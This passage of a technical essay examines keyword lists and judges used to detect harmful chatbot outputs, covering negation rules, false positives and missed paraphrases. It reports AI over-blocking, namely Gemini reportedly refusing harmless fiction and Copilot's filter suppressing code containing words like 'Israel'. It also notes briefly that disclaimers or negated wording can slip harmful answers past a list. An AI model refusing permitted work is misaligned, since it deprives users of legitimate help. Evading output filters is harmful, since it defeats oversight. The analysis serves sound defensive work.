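The judges give graded scores, so the shortcut with AUC doesn't work for them. Their false positive rates follow from their precision and recall in a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. For the GPT-4o-mini judge:

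f = r × (1 − precision) / precision = 0.94 × 0.175 / 0.825 = 0.20

| Detector | False positive rate | Precision in Luo's test | Precision at 1 in 100 | Precision at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 8.3% | 86.4% | 5.7% | 0.6% |
| Two-step judge, DeepSeek | 8.0% | 90.0% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| Two-step judge, GPT-4o-mini | 20% | 82.5% | 4.5% | 0.5% |

Suppose a service produces 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are violations. The list would flag about 50 of the violations and 820 harmless outputs. The GPT-4o-mini judge would flag 94 violations and nearly 2,000 harmless outputs. If every flag blocks an answer, neither result is acceptable. The fairest comparison is with the DeepSeek judge, which has almost the same false positive rate as the list but would flag 72 violations, about 22 more than the list.

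These figures are rough. The list's published results are consistent with a test of 103 harmful and 97 harmless answers in which the list flagged 51 of the harmful answers and 8 of the harmless ones, although Luo describes two sets of 200. With only eight false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be from 4% to 15%. If one output in 100 contained a violation, the list's precision would then be between about 3% and 11%.

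The 8.3% figure may also overstate the false positive rate in ordinary use, because the harmless answers came from a safety dataset, where many of the questions concern crime, hacking or abuse. Most people ask chatbots about recipes, code and homework, and those answers rarely mention identity theft. If one answer in 100 were a violation, the list would need a false positive rate of 0.5% for half of its hits to be correct. It might achieve that on a general-purpose chatbot, but almost certainly not on a bank's chatbot that keeps warning customers about phishing.

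The base rate is uncertain. Privacy violations are probably rarer than the toxic language that detectors found in a few percent of chatbots' turns, so one in 1,000 may be closer to the truth than one in 100. A developer could estimate the rate by having people read a random sample of outputs, but at one in 1,000, the readers would need to check about 1,000 outputs to expect a single violation.

### Information sent to the wrong recipient

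Suppose Marta Quill has an assistant that can read her calendar and answer her email. It writes, "Marta is at the fertility clinic until noon on Thursday." This is a helpful answer if it goes to her partner, but it may be a serious breach of her privacy if it goes to her employer. The words are the same, so any detector that uses only the output must classify both messages the same way. Adding "clinic" to a keyword list would also block the message to her partner.

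In the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, a flow of information respects privacy if it follows the norms of the setting in which people shared the information. Patients expect their doctor to tell a specialist about their illness, but not to tell their landlord. Checking this requires knowing who sent the information, who is receiving it, whom it concerns and on what terms it was shared, and the output may contain none of these details.

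DialogGuard's judges receive the user's message as well as the model's answer, so they have more information than its word list does. They still couldn't identify the recipient as Marta's employer unless the conversation included that fact. A judge that received the recipient's identity and Marta's instructions might make a reasonable decision, but its decision would be a guess if her instructions didn't cover the case.

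It is usually safer to prevent the mistake before the model writes anything. An assistant that can't open Marta's medical appointments while writing to her employer can't reveal them. Patterns can help in a few cases where the rule is simple. If a shop's chatbot writes an account number, a pattern can find the number, but a program must then check the customer database to determine whether it belongs to the customer who is logged in.

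## Negation, quotation and other causes of false positives

People and language models often use words associated with a harm for innocent reasons, and different reasons need different fixes. The table shows nine causes of false positives, each with an invented model output and the list entry that flags it.

| Cause | Model output | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | The app does not track your location. | track |
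| Refusal | I can't help you secretly monitor your partner. | secretly monitor |
| Warning or advice | Never share a password, even with a colleague. | password |
| Quotation or reporting | The court heard that he had texted her, "I know where you live." | I know where you live |
| Fiction | The detective hid a tracker under the smuggler's car. | tracker |
| Second meaning | The president's address lasted forty minutes. | address |
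| Proper name | Philip K. Dick wrote the novel behind *Blade Runner*. | dick |
| A group's name for itself | The choir welcomes gay and lesbian singers. | gay |
| Reclaimed slur | She teaches queer history at the local college. | queer |

Whole-word matching, which prevents substring errors such as "ass" in "assistant", would not help with any of these.

Refusals are the cause of false positives most specific to language models, since people on social media rarely decline a request in writing. Refusals distorted the keyword scores in Akram and colleagues' experiment. Warnings and advice are probably also more common in model outputs than in posts, because many people use chatbots to look things up. Chatbots also write fiction and quote people when users ask them to.

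Words with more than one meaning are a particular problem for privacy lists, which include everyday words such as "address" and "track". Srba and colleagues point out that people can use some slurs in a friendly way. Such reclaimed slurs are probably rarer in model outputs than in posts, because a chatbot is unlikely to use them this way unless it is asked to edit or continue a user's own writing.

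### How NegEx detects negation

Denials, refusals and many warnings contain a word such as "not", "can't" or "never", so a program can look for these words near a list entry. The best-known method for this comes from medicine. Doctors record what a patient doesn't have as well as what the patient has, so a search for "pneumonia" also finds people whose doctors ruled it out. Weng, Liu and Chen (2023), in *Deep Learning Approach for Negation and Speculation Detection*, examined 6,000 radiology reports from a hospital in Taiwan and found that 39% of the important diagnostic keywords were in statements that denied a finding or mentioned it without any sign that the patient had it. For "pneumothorax", a collapsed lung, the figure was 76%.

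Chapman, Bridewell and colleagues (2001), in *A Simple Algorithm for Identifying Negated Findings and Diseases in Discharge Summaries*, introduced a set of rules called NegEx. A discharge summary is the report that a doctor writes when a patient leaves hospital. NegEx processes it one sentence at a time:

1. It removes the punctuation and replaces each disease or finding with a code, so that "chest pain" counts as one word.
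2. It looks for false triggers, which are phrases that resemble a denial but aren't one, such as "gram negative" (a type of bacteria) and "not certain if". It disregards the negation words inside them.
3. It looks for trigger phrases. Most come before the disease, such as "no", "denies" and "without". A few come after it, such as "unlikely".
4. If there are no more than five words between a trigger and a disease, it marks the disease as absent. This range is the window.

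Later versions added terminating words, which end the window early. According to Skeppstedt's *Negation detection in Swedish clinical text* (2011), the second version of NegEx has a list of conjunctions for this purpose. *ConText* (Chapman, Chu and Dowling, 2007) gives the example "She denies headache but complains of dizziness". If "but" did not end the window, "denies" would also negate "dizziness".

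A filter can apply NegEx's rules to the entries of a harm lexicon instead of diseases, and ignore any match the rules mark as negated. It should ignore only that match and keep checking the rest of the output. The 2001 version of NegEx treated repeated mentions of a disease in one sentence as a single mention. The denial in the first half of "I do not usually give out a home address, but her home address is 9 Tanner Row" would therefore make it ignore both matches for "home address".

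### Running the rules on seven sentences

The next table applies two versions of the rules to invented outputs. The first version uses the phrase lists from 2001, which lack "can't", "never" and "not only". The second adds "can't" and "never" as triggers, "not only" as a false trigger and "but" as a terminating word. Current software has similar lists. Phentrieve's *negation detection* includes "not only" as a false trigger and "but" as a terminating word. negspacy, a version of NegEx for the software library spaCy, has phrase sets for both general and clinical English.

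| Output | Entry | Right decision | 2001 lists | Extended lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I can't help you secretly monitor your partner. | secretly monitor | ignore | flag | ignore |
| Never share a password. | password | ignore | flag | ignore |
| Not only did he leak her address, he posted it twice. | leak her address | flag | ignore | flag |
| There's no reason not to secretly monitor your partner. | secretly monitor | flag | ignore | ignore |
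| I do not have her email, but she lives at 9 Tanner Row. | lives at | flag | ignore | flag |
| I'm not supposed to share this: she lives at 9 Tanner Row. | lives at | flag | ignore | ignore |
| Never tell her about the hidden camera. | hidden camera | flag | flag | ignore |
| Errors | | | 6 | 3 |

Flagging the third sentence is right only in the sense that he did leak the address. The same sentence could appear in a news report, where flagging it would be a false positive with a different cause.

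The extended lists make half as many errors, but in all three they miss something harmful. The fourth sentence is a double negation that encourages spying. Both "no" and "not" are close enough to the entry for the rules to ignore the match, and the rules don't account for two negatives cancelling each other. Counting the triggers and ignoring a match only when their number is odd would fix this error. But it would also flag "No, you must not secretly monitor your partner", where the second negative reinforces the first. Listing "no reason not to" as a false trigger is safer, although it covers only that phrase.

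In the sixth sentence, a disclaimer comes just before a real disclosure. Exactly five words separate "not" from "lives at", and the sentence has no "but" to end the window. A program that kept the punctuation could end the window at the colon. Ending it at every comma as well would cause errors in lists, such as "no cyanosis, clubbing, or edema" in a medical report, where "no" applies to all three.

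The last sentence was classified correctly until the owner added "never" as a negation trigger. "Never" applies to telling her, and the camera is real. Analyzing the grammar doesn't fully solve this problem either. Chapman and colleagues compare "We did not treat the infection" with "We did not detect an infection", which have nearly the same structure, although the patient has an infection only in the first. Telling them apart requires knowing what "treat" and "detect" mean.

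The window can also be too short. In "I won't share anyone's phone number, workplace, car registration or home address", with "won't" as a trigger, the phone number is inside the window but the home address is outside it, so the program would flag the refusal. ConText extends the window to the end of the sentence unless a terminating word comes first. This would prevent the false positive here, but it would also make the program miss a disclosure that comes long after a disclaimer in the same sentence.

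Formatting in chatbots' answers causes further errors. NegEx checks one sentence at a time, so if an answer lists "Secretly monitor your partner" under the heading "Never do any of these", NegEx would miss the "never". Weng and colleagues also found that the software didn't recognise "No" in "1.No evidence of tumor" because there was no space after the number. Asterisks around a bold word could cause the same error, so a program should remove the formatting before it looks for triggers.

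### NegEx's accuracy and what it costs in recall

Three physicians labelled 1,235 mentions of findings and diseases in the 2001 test. Half of the 1,000 sentences contained a negation phrase. NegEx identified 77.8% of the absent findings, and 84.5% of the findings it marked as absent were absent. An older program with six triggers and no limit on the window identified more of the absent findings (88.3%), but its markings were correct less often (68.4%). Three phrases, "no", "without" and "no evidence of", accounted for 82% of NegEx's correct decisions. When NegEx marked a finding as absent because of "not", it was correct only 58% of the time.

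For a harm lexicon, these figures have to be turned round. When NegEx wrongly marks a disease as absent, the equivalent error in a lexicon is ignoring a harmful output. The physicians considered 343 of the 1,235 mentions absent, so a plain keyword search that flagged every mention would have had a precision of 892/1,235, or 72.2%. NegEx's published rates imply that it marked 316 mentions as absent, 49 of them wrongly. Ignoring all 316 would leave 919 hits, 843 of them correct. Precision would rise to 91.7%, and 843 of the 892 real mentions, or 94.5%, would remain. (The 892 include 164 that the physicians found ambiguous.)

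In 2023, Weng and colleagues measured the same trade-off directly by comparing a version of NegEx tuned for their own reports with ALBERT, a small language model they had trained on 4,500 labelled reports. The recall column shows the share of genuine keyword hits that remained.

| Test and method | Precision with no negation rule | Precision with the method | Recall with the method |
|---|---|---|---|
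| Discharge summaries, NegEx (2001) | 72.2% | 91.7% | 94.5% |
| Radiology reports, tuned NegEx (2023) | 75.2% | 98.6% | 95.9% |
| Radiology reports, ALBERT (2023) | 75.2% | 99.8% | 99.7% |

The rules hid between 4% and 6% of the genuine hits. A harm lexicon's recall would fall from 60% to about 57.5% if it lost hits at the rate of the tuned version. That is a small loss in exchange for removing nearly all the false hits caused by negation, at least if the list only selects outputs for review.

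The loss could well be larger for a chatbot. A doctor seldom has reason to put a disclaimer before a diagnosis, but a model that has learned to be cautious may begin a harmful answer with one. Someone who knows that the list exempts negated phrases could also ask for wording that exploits this. If the list is the only safeguard against a severe harm, its owner should probably accept the false positives and not exempt negated phrases.

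### What later methods improved

ConText detected negation in 90 emergency department reports with 97% precision and 97% recall. Its developers suggest several reasons, besides its longer window, why it did better than NegEx. For example, ConText handled only 55 conditions, and another program had already dealt with some of the negations, such as "afebrile" (without fever).

A negation detector's score on one kind of text is a poor guide to its score on another. Wu, Miller and colleagues (2014), in *Negation's Not Solved*, ran unmodified NegEx rules on four collections of medical text. The rules had an F1 of 95.3% on the NegEx test set, but only 62.3% on a collection of radiology and breast cancer notes from two other institutions. On those notes, models trained only on other collections scored between 58.6% and 79.0%, while a model trained on notes from the same collection scored 93.5%.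 Chatbots' answers differ from medical notes far more than one hospital's notes differ from another's, so nobody should expect clinical rules to score as well on them as on the NegEx test set.

Translating the rules into another language also causes errors. Skeppstedt translated 148 trigger phrases into Swedish, partly with Google Translate. Recall was about the same as in English, but precision was 75.2%, compared with 84.5% in English. One reason is that the Swedish word for "without", "utan", can also mean "but", which makes it both a trigger and a terminating word.

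Recent results suggest that tuned rules are still useful, but trained models are better. *ClinicalBench* (2026) reports an F1 of 97.0% for negation with 122 tuned trigger patterns, although the test had only 189 labelled mentions across all its categories. *Beyond Negation Detection* (Kocaman, Gul and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods for recognising absent conditions. NegEx scored 0.897, slightly above GPT-4o at 0.891, and the researchers' own fine-tuned model scored 0.975. The researchers work for the company that sells the top-scoring software, but Weng and colleagues' results also rank trained models above rules.

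General language models have since improved. *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection* (Weng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1 of 0.974 for GPT-5.3 Chat when given ten examples, and between 0.982 and 0.985 for three small models trained on 4,200 labelled reports. Checking 1,200 reports cost $21.80 with GPT-5.3 Chat and $0.01 with one of the small models. A list owner without labelled outputs could therefore check the hits with a general model, and train a small one later if the cost becomes a problem.

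Weng and colleagues' trained models improve on NegEx mainly because they can use more than one sentence. A report may say that a scan shows no sign of a large stroke, then suggest another scan "to exclude" a very recent one. NegEx can't use the first sentence to interpret the second, but the trained models did so reliably. The same ability should help with a list of bad ideas under the heading "Never do any of these".

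### Exceptions, nearby words, quotation marks and dropped entries

Negation rules don't prevent false positives on phrases like "the president's address" or "Philip K. Dick". Four other remedies can help, but each can also cause the list to miss harmful outputs. The loss in recall is the share of all harmful outputs that no longer match any entry once the remedy is in place. An output that also contains another entry stays flagged, so the loss depends on the rest of the list.

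An exception list contains harmless phrases that include an entry from the keyword list, such as "Philip K. Dick" or "password manager". The program searches for the longer phrase first and ignores the entry inside it. An exception for a famous author's full name would hide almost no harmful outputs. An exception for "password manager" is riskier because it would also clear "Here's how to get into his password manager without him noticing". Missing only that output among 100 harmful ones would lower recall by one percentage point. The exception should cover only the words in the phrase. If "password manager" in the first paragraph exempted the whole answer, the program would miss a leaked password in the second.

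Exception lists suit proper names and fixed phrases, but nobody can list every innocent use of "address". For a word with several common meanings, the owner can require other words nearby. A rule might count "lives at" only when a number appears within the next five words. It would flag "Marta Quill lives at 9 Tanner Row" and ignore "The otter lives at the river's edge". It would also miss "Marta Quill lives at the old bakery on Tanner Row", which reveals where she lives just as clearly.

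Requiring supporting evidence for a match can greatly reduce recall. The two-entry rule in *No Language Left Behind* cut recall on English comments by more than 50 percentage points, but it was unusually strict, since it accepted only other entries as evidence. A requirement written for one ambiguous entry should reduce recall much less, because the rest of the list still works as before.

Ignoring text inside quotation marks would clear the court report about a threatening message. Unfortunately, chatbots also put quotation marks around text that they have written for the user:

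- The court heard that he had texted her, "I know where you live."
- Text her this tonight: "I know where you live."

The second output is a threat ready to send, and the exemption would hide it. The number of harmful outputs missed this way depends on how often people ask the chatbot for messages, letters or dialogue. Suppose the hypothetical list from the first section catches 60 of 100 harmful outputs, 12 of those 60 only through words in quotation marks. The exemption would reduce its recall from 60% to 48%. The exemption also wouldn't cover reported speech without quotation marks, such as "He told her that he knew where she lived". And if the model left out a closing quotation mark, a badly written program might ignore the rest of the answer.

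Fiction is harder still, because a story may contain no marker near the entry. A program could ignore every answer to a request for a story, but it would then miss any story that contains a real person's address or working instructions for spying on someone. It is better to send such hits to a reviewer or a language-model judge that can read the request and the whole answer.

The last remedy is to drop the entry. *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025) reports that Hatebase, a large online database of hate speech terms, lists "India" as a slur, although nearly everyone who uses the word means the country. Keeping the entry would have caused more than a few false positives, because the researchers planned to expand their list automatically with words of similar meaning, and "India" would have added the names of other countries.

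Dropping "India" should reduce recall very little, but dropping "lives at" from a three-entry privacy list could reduce it a great deal. Before dropping an entry, the owner can measure the loss by counting the labelled harmful outputs that only that entry matches. In the earlier example of a deleted entry, there were five such outputs among 100, so recall fell by five percentage points.

### Whose text the errors remove

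Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, had crowdworkers label about 25,000 tweets that each contained at least one term from the Hatebase lexicon. The workers judged fewer than 6% to be hate speech, about 77% to be offensive but not hateful, and about 17% to be neither. The lexicon's precision was therefore below 6% for hate speech and about 83% for offensive language in general. Most of the errors came from treating rude language as hatred, so the lexicon would have flagged people whose friends swear a lot far more often than equally harmless people whose friends don't. Davidson and colleagues concluded that anyone who must use a lexicon should prefer a small, precise one to a large one with higher recall.

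The filter on C4 is a well-known example of unequal errors. C4 is a huge collection of web pages that Google researchers assembled in 2019 for training language models. They removed every page that contained any word from a public list of about 400 "dirty" and "naughty" words. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports that only about 31% of a sample of the removed pages belonged to groups of pages that were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics.

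Dodge and colleagues also estimated the dialect of each page with an automatic tool. The blocklist removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in White-aligned English. It was also especially likely to remove pages that mentioned lesbian or gay people, many of which were neither sexual nor offensive. The dialect tool was imperfect, but the differences between dialects are too large to dismiss as noise. The blocklist filtered training data rather than a chatbot's answers, so a model trained on C4 saw less text by and about these groups.

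An early filter in GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests computer code, checked both users' inputs and the model's outputs. In 2021 Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, decoded most of the filter's list of 1,170 terms, which GitHub had stored in scrambled form. The list contained slurs, but also ordinary words for places and political identities, including "Israel", "Palestine" and "socialist". Copilot made no suggestion when the filter found a listed term, which would have hindered a programmer building a menu of countries or a survey about politics.

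C4 and the 2021 version of Copilot do not show how current products behave. But the Hatebase list that researchers used in 2025 still included "India", so anyone who adopts an old list can repeat the same kind of mistake.

In 2026, users also complained about filters that seemed to react to single words. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026), a post on an anonymous blog, collects reports from users of Google's Gemini app after an update in late August. Writers said that the app refused harmless fiction that mentioned blood or injury, and one user said that it treated a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format, as a security risk. The app's average Play Store rating fell from 4.66 to 3.86 in the reviews that followed. These reports don't prove that Google was using a word list, because trained classifiers also make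 mistakes over negation and identity terms, and the two can look the same from the outside.

False positives from a privacy list probably most affect people trying to protect themselves. Someone who thinks an ex-partner has put a tracker in their car will ask about trackers, hidden cameras and passwords, and a useful answer has to contain those words. If every hit blocks an answer, this person loses more answers than someone asking for recipes. An overall false positive rate would not reveal this, because far more people ask for recipes.

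## Paraphrase, implied harm and what a list misses

A list can only flag an output that contains one of its entries, so its recall depends on how a harm happens to be worded. Suppose wording i accounts for a share pᵢ of the harmful outputs, and let mᵢ be 1 if that wording contains an entry and 0 if it doesn't. Then:

recall = Σᵢ pᵢmᵢ

A new entry raises recall only by the share of harmful outputs that use its wording and match no existing entry. Common wordings usually go on the list early, so later entries tend to add less. Some harmful outputs contain no word that anyone would sensibly list. ETOX, which searches text for entries on the Toxicity-200 lists, can't find these outputs. *ReSeTOX* (García Gilabert, Escolano and Costa-jussà, 2023) calls this a "huge shortcoming" but uses ETOX anyway because it covers 200 languages and is transparent.

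### One disclosure in six wordings

The privacy list from the first section contains "home address", "lives at" and "phone number". Each of the six invented outputs below reveals that Marta Quill's home is 9 Tanner Row.

The table compares exact matching, base-form matching and similarity matching. Similarity matching turns each entry and each short phrase in the output into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It reports a match if an entry's embedding and a phrase's embedding are close enough. Embeddings come from models trained on large amounts of text, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar numbers.

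| Output | Exact | Base form | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta Quill lives at 9 Tanner Row. | hit | hit | hit |
| Marta Quill has lived at 9 Tanner Row since May. | miss | hit | hit |
| Marta Quill resides at 9 Tanner Row. | miss | miss | hit |
| Marta Quill's crib is 9 Tanner Row. | miss | miss | possible hit |
| Send it to Marta Quill, 9 Tanner Row. | miss | miss | miss |
| Ring the bell at 9 Tanner Row after six, and Marta Quill will come down in her slippers. | miss | miss | miss |

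The last column is a guess at what a typical embedding would do. "Crib" is uncertain because a model trained on social media may place it near "home", while one trained on news may place it near "cot".

If the six wordings were equally common, exact matching would have a recall of 17%, base-form matching 33%, and similarity matching 50% or 67%. If half of all disclosures used "lives at" and the other wordings had 10% each, recall would be 50% for exact matching, 60% for base-form matching, and 70% or 80% for similarity matching. So the same list can have high or low recall depending on which wordings a model uses most often.

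"Send it to Marta Quill, 9 Tanner Row" directly discloses a person's address, but it contains no word such as "lives" or "home" for a keyword list to match. A pattern for street addresses would match it, but would also match the addresses of shops and museums that a chatbot recommends.

### Kinds of miss

| Kind of miss | Example | Would a new entry help? |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | "resides at" instead of "lives at" | Yes |
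| Euphemism or coded term | "dual citizens", as a hint that Jewish Americans are disloyal | Yes, but with many false positives |
| New slang | "open the box", for publishing someone's private details | Yes, once the owner has heard of it |
| Another language | "Marta Quill vive en Tanner Row 9" | Yes, on a list for that language |
| Stereotype or implication | "She's very well spoken, considering where she's from." | Rarely |
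| Harm spread over several sentences | "Marta Quill works at the bakery on Tanner Row. Her flat is right above it." | Rarely |

*Making FETCH! Happen* (Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues, 2024) studies dog whistles, expressions that sound innocent to most people but have a second meaning for an intended audience. One of its examples is "dual citizens", which as a list entry would also flag answers about holding two passports. *New Terms, New Toxicity* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records a Chinese slang term that translates as "open the box", and an entry for that phrase would also match instructions for unpacking a new phone.

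A rule could flag the two sentences about the bakery by requiring "works at" and "flat" in the same output, but it would also flag advice on renting near a new job. Deliberate respelling also defeats exact matching, because the altered word isn't on the list.

### Hate speech without listed words

For *Latent Hatred*, ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021) built a dataset of tweets in which an ordinary word list would find almost nothing. They gathered 4.7 million tweets from the accounts of American hate groups and kept those with words typical of each group's ideology. They then removed tweets that an existing classifier flagged as offensive, and any that contained a term from Hatebase or a list of swear words. Of the tweets that crowdworkers labelled afterwards, 4,909 were implicitly hateful, 933 were explicitly hateful and 13,291 were not hateful.

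A filter made from the same two lists would have had a recall of zero on those 5,842 hateful tweets. That follows from how the researchers chose the tweets, so it can't show what share of all hate speech a list would miss. Their comparison of several collections gives a better idea. It reports how many of the hateful posts in each one contain a swear word:

| Collection | Selection of posts | Hateful posts with a swear word |
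|---|---|---|
| Founta | Offensive terms | 73.9% |
| Davidson | Hatebase terms | 69.8% |
| Gab, a social network | Random sample | 28.2% |
| Stormfront, a white supremacist forum | One hate group | 7.8% |
| *Latent Hatred* | Hate groups, listed terms removed | 3.2% |

The random sample is probably the most realistic of these, at least for Gab. A list of the same swear words would have found at most 28% of the sample's hateful posts, though a list with more slurs would probably do better. Researchers found the tweets in the top two rows by searching for offensive words, so a similar list will have misleadingly high recall when tested on them.

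ElSherief and colleagues also examined 100 hateful tweets that their best classifier had missed. Fifteen contained coded symbols and 17 contained colloquial or idiomatic phrases, and a list could include some of these symbols and phrases. The harm in 25 lay in how the tweet framed a person or group. The harm in 19 lay in the link between two statements, as in "I like him and he's white", which no sensible list entry would match. Fifteen were ironic. Some tweets had more than one of these features.

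Language models can also write toxic text without slurs or swear words. For *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 produce 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, half of them toxic and half harmless. They gave the model example sentences without slurs or swear words, and 98.2% of its statements had none either. Among the toxic statements, this share ranged from 93.9% to 99.8% depending on the group, so a list of slurs and swear words could have found at most about 6% of the toxic statements about any group. In a human evaluation, annotators labelled 94.5% of the toxic examples as hate speech. Because the prompts encouraged this style, the results are little guide to how often an ordinary chatbot writes this way.

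### Recent tests

Cui and colleagues collected 974 Chinese terms that look harmless but have acquired a toxic meaning, such as "Android" for a person of low status. They tested commercial moderation services and language models on 490 toxic sentences that use such terms:

| Detector | Toxic sentences flagged |
|---|---|
| Baidu moderation | 0% |
| Perspective | 5.9% |
| Tencent moderation | 16.5% |
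| Aliyun comment moderation | 21.2% |
| Aliyun user content moderation | 26.3% |
| GPT-4o | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-Max | 85.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 91.8% |
| SeTox, the researchers' own model | 92.9% |

Baidu's zero is little evidence of how well the service detects slang in particular, because it also flagged none of the ordinary toxic sentences in a separate test. Newer language models mostly did better than older ones, which would make sense if they were trained on more recent slang. One term in the collection, "spring mountain philosophy", dates from a television gala in February 2024. A model whose training data ended in October 2023 invented a harmless meaning for it.

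SeTox is a small model trained to look up unfamiliar terms on the web. The model it is based on flagged 62.1% of the toxic sentences. Training without web search raised this to 87.6%, and search added about another five percentage points.

A list of the 974 terms would have done very well on this test, since the researchers built the toxic sentences around terms they had already collected. Adding entries can fix misses caused by new slang, but only after someone has noticed the slang.

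Implied hate is also a problem for methods that try to prevent toxic output. Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, tested one such method, DExperts, on GPT-2 Small, an old and very small model. As the model writes, DExperts raises the probability of words that a model trained on harmless comments rates as likely, and lowers the probability of words that a model trained on toxic comments rates as likely. With DExperts, the share of continuations that Perspective scored as toxic fell from 4.2% to zero on prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, but was 1.5% on ToxiGen prompts, which lead towards implied hate.

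The difference between 100% and 98.5% safe, which Surana and colleagues call brittleness, is small. Its cause is unclear because they didn't run the unmodified model on the ToxiGen prompts and allowed 30 tokens of output there instead of 20. The true gap could also be much larger, because Perspective did all the scoring and may have missed a good deal of implied hate in GPT-2's output. On the *Latent Hatred* tweets, Perspective had an F1 of only 55.2%, while the best trained classifier reached 70.4%.

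### Ways to expand a list

One way to find more wordings is to search for the nearest neighbours of existing entries, which are called seeds. A program computes an embedding for every word in a large collection of text and compares it with the seeds' embeddings, usually by cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u and v are the two embeddings. The result is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if the words have little in common. The list's owner accepts words above some threshold, preferably after reading them. *Culture Matters in Toxic Language Detection in Persian* (2025) describes a list that grew from 377 keywords to 604 in this way, after the researchers had removed duplicates and irrelevant words. They then used the list to label old tweets and treated any tweet without a keyword as neutral. A classifier trained on those labels would learn to treat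 hatred expressed in unlisted words as neutral too.

A language model can also propose entries. For part of their collection, Cui and colleagues had a small model pick out possible slang from comments on Weibo, a Chinese social network. A larger model then read the top nine Google results for each candidate and decided whether it had a toxic meaning, and people reviewed the output twice. Requiring evidence from search results keeps out meanings the model has made up, but it probably also delays adding the newest slang, which few web pages explain yet.

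A model's suggestions can change a lot from one run to the next. In *HALTT*, Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026) gave two Gemini 3 models 522 words and asked which were hateful, once by the standards of the early 20th century and once by today's. They wanted words whose status had changed, such as "snowflake". Two runs of the same model shared only about 20% of these words on average, and runs of different models shared about 5%. They therefore ran each model ten times, pooled its answers, and kept the 23 words in both pools, then rejected four by hand. A list owner who asks a model only once will probably miss many good candidates.

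Checking candidate words for a list takes expertise. In *IYKYK*, de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) used a statistical method to extract 3,050 candidate words from each of two extremist forums. Specialists in the groups' online rhetoric accepted 1,401 words (46%) from one forum as the group's own jargon, but only 399 (13%) from the other. The best of seven language models matched the specialists' judgments with an F1 of 80.0% on the first forum and 64.4% on the second. Showing the models example posts generally raised recall but lowered precision. The models were from 2024, and current ones may well do better.

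The owner can also collect harmful outputs that the list missed, from users' complaints, a second detector or a random sample, and use the log-odds ratio to find words that are unusually common in them. This works for missed synonyms and slang. But if the missed outputs resemble the one about Marta Quill's doorbell, the calculation will pick out ordinary words such as "bell" and "slippers".

### The 2025 adaptive framework

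*Evolving Hate Speech Online*, which reported the "India" entry in Hatebase, describes a complete system for keeping a list up to date. It has five steps:

1. The researchers merged six public lists, with more than 16,000 entries in total. They removed duplicates, words that aren't English, very common words and words that are harmless in most uses. This left 749 seeds.
2. They computed embeddings for the words in their collection of tweets, using three different models.
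3. They flagged every word with a cosine similarity of at least 0.75 to a seed, after trying 0.7, 0.75 and 0.8.
4. They read all the flagged words and rejected 36% as harmless or irrelevant.
5. They gave the expanded list to classifiers as extra information about each tweet.

Country names such as "India" had to be removed in the first step because people write about most countries in similar contexts, so one name would have brought in the others. The same would happen with "address" on a privacy list, which might bring in "email", "website" and "speech".

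The expanded list had between 1,006 and 1,433 words, depending on the embedding model. The researchers tested each version with two simple classifiers, which gives six comparisons with the original seeds. Overall accuracy rose in all six, from 76% to as much as 82% for one classifier and from 79% to as much as 85% for the other. But recall on hateful tweets, which expansion is supposed to improve, rose in only one comparison (from 74% to 93%). It stayed the same in one and fell in four. Two rows of the results, for different classifiers and lists, have identical figures, which looks like a copying error.

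The researchers also added the lists to six larger classifiers and tested them on the *Latent Hatred* tweets. Five of the six had the same F1 with the expanded list as with the seeds, which is roughly what one would expect if the harm in those tweets seldom depends on a particular word.

The case for updates is also weaker than it looks. Older classifiers fell from 90% accuracy to 76% on a different collection of tweets, which the researchers attribute to changing language. But the "newer" tweets date from 2016 and 2017, and the paper that introduced the classifiers appeared in 2017. The drop is more likely due to differences in how the two teams chose and labelled tweets.

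### Lowering the similarity threshold

An owner cannot solve paraphrase by lowering the expansion threshold until the list covers every wording. The next table shows why, using the hypothetical list that flags 150 of 10,000 outputs, including 60 of the 100 harmful ones. The similarities and counts are invented.

| Threshold | Phrases added at this step | Harmful outputs flagged | Harmless outputs flagged | Recall | Precision |
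|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No expansion | none | 60 | 90 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.8 | resides at | 65 | 105 | 65% | 38% |
| 0.7 | stays at, based at | 70 | 280 | 70% | 20% |
| 0.6 | works at, located at | 73 | 1,150 | 73% | 6% |

Close neighbours of "lives at" are mostly synonyms, so adding them to the list produces few false positives. More distant neighbours are phrases about places in general, which chatbots often use in harmless answers. Recall rises by only three points at the last step, because the remaining harmful outputs have little in common with the seed phrases.

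Sasse and colleagues' measurements point the same way. They gave several methods a fifth of the known dog whistles in a collection and asked them to find the rest. The embedding method took the ten nearest neighbours of each seed, then the neighbours of those words, and so on for ten rounds. Most versions scored best after only one or two rounds. These are the results for three methods on seven million tweets, most of which contained no dog whistle:

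| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours of single words | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Hate speech classifier, then keyword extraction | 10.0% | 1.5% |
| Small language model asked to name dog whistles | 0.9% | 60.3% |

Precision here is the share of proposed terms that are real dog whistles. The language model found most of the missing terms, but someone would have had to read more than 100 proposals for each correct one. The test was somewhat unfair to the methods, because a genuine dog whistle counted as an error if it wasn't in the researchers' glossary. The language model was also a small one from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B. On a collection of Reddit posts that all contained a dog whistle, the best language model had a precision of 20.3% and a recall of 56.3%. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from searching through harmless text.

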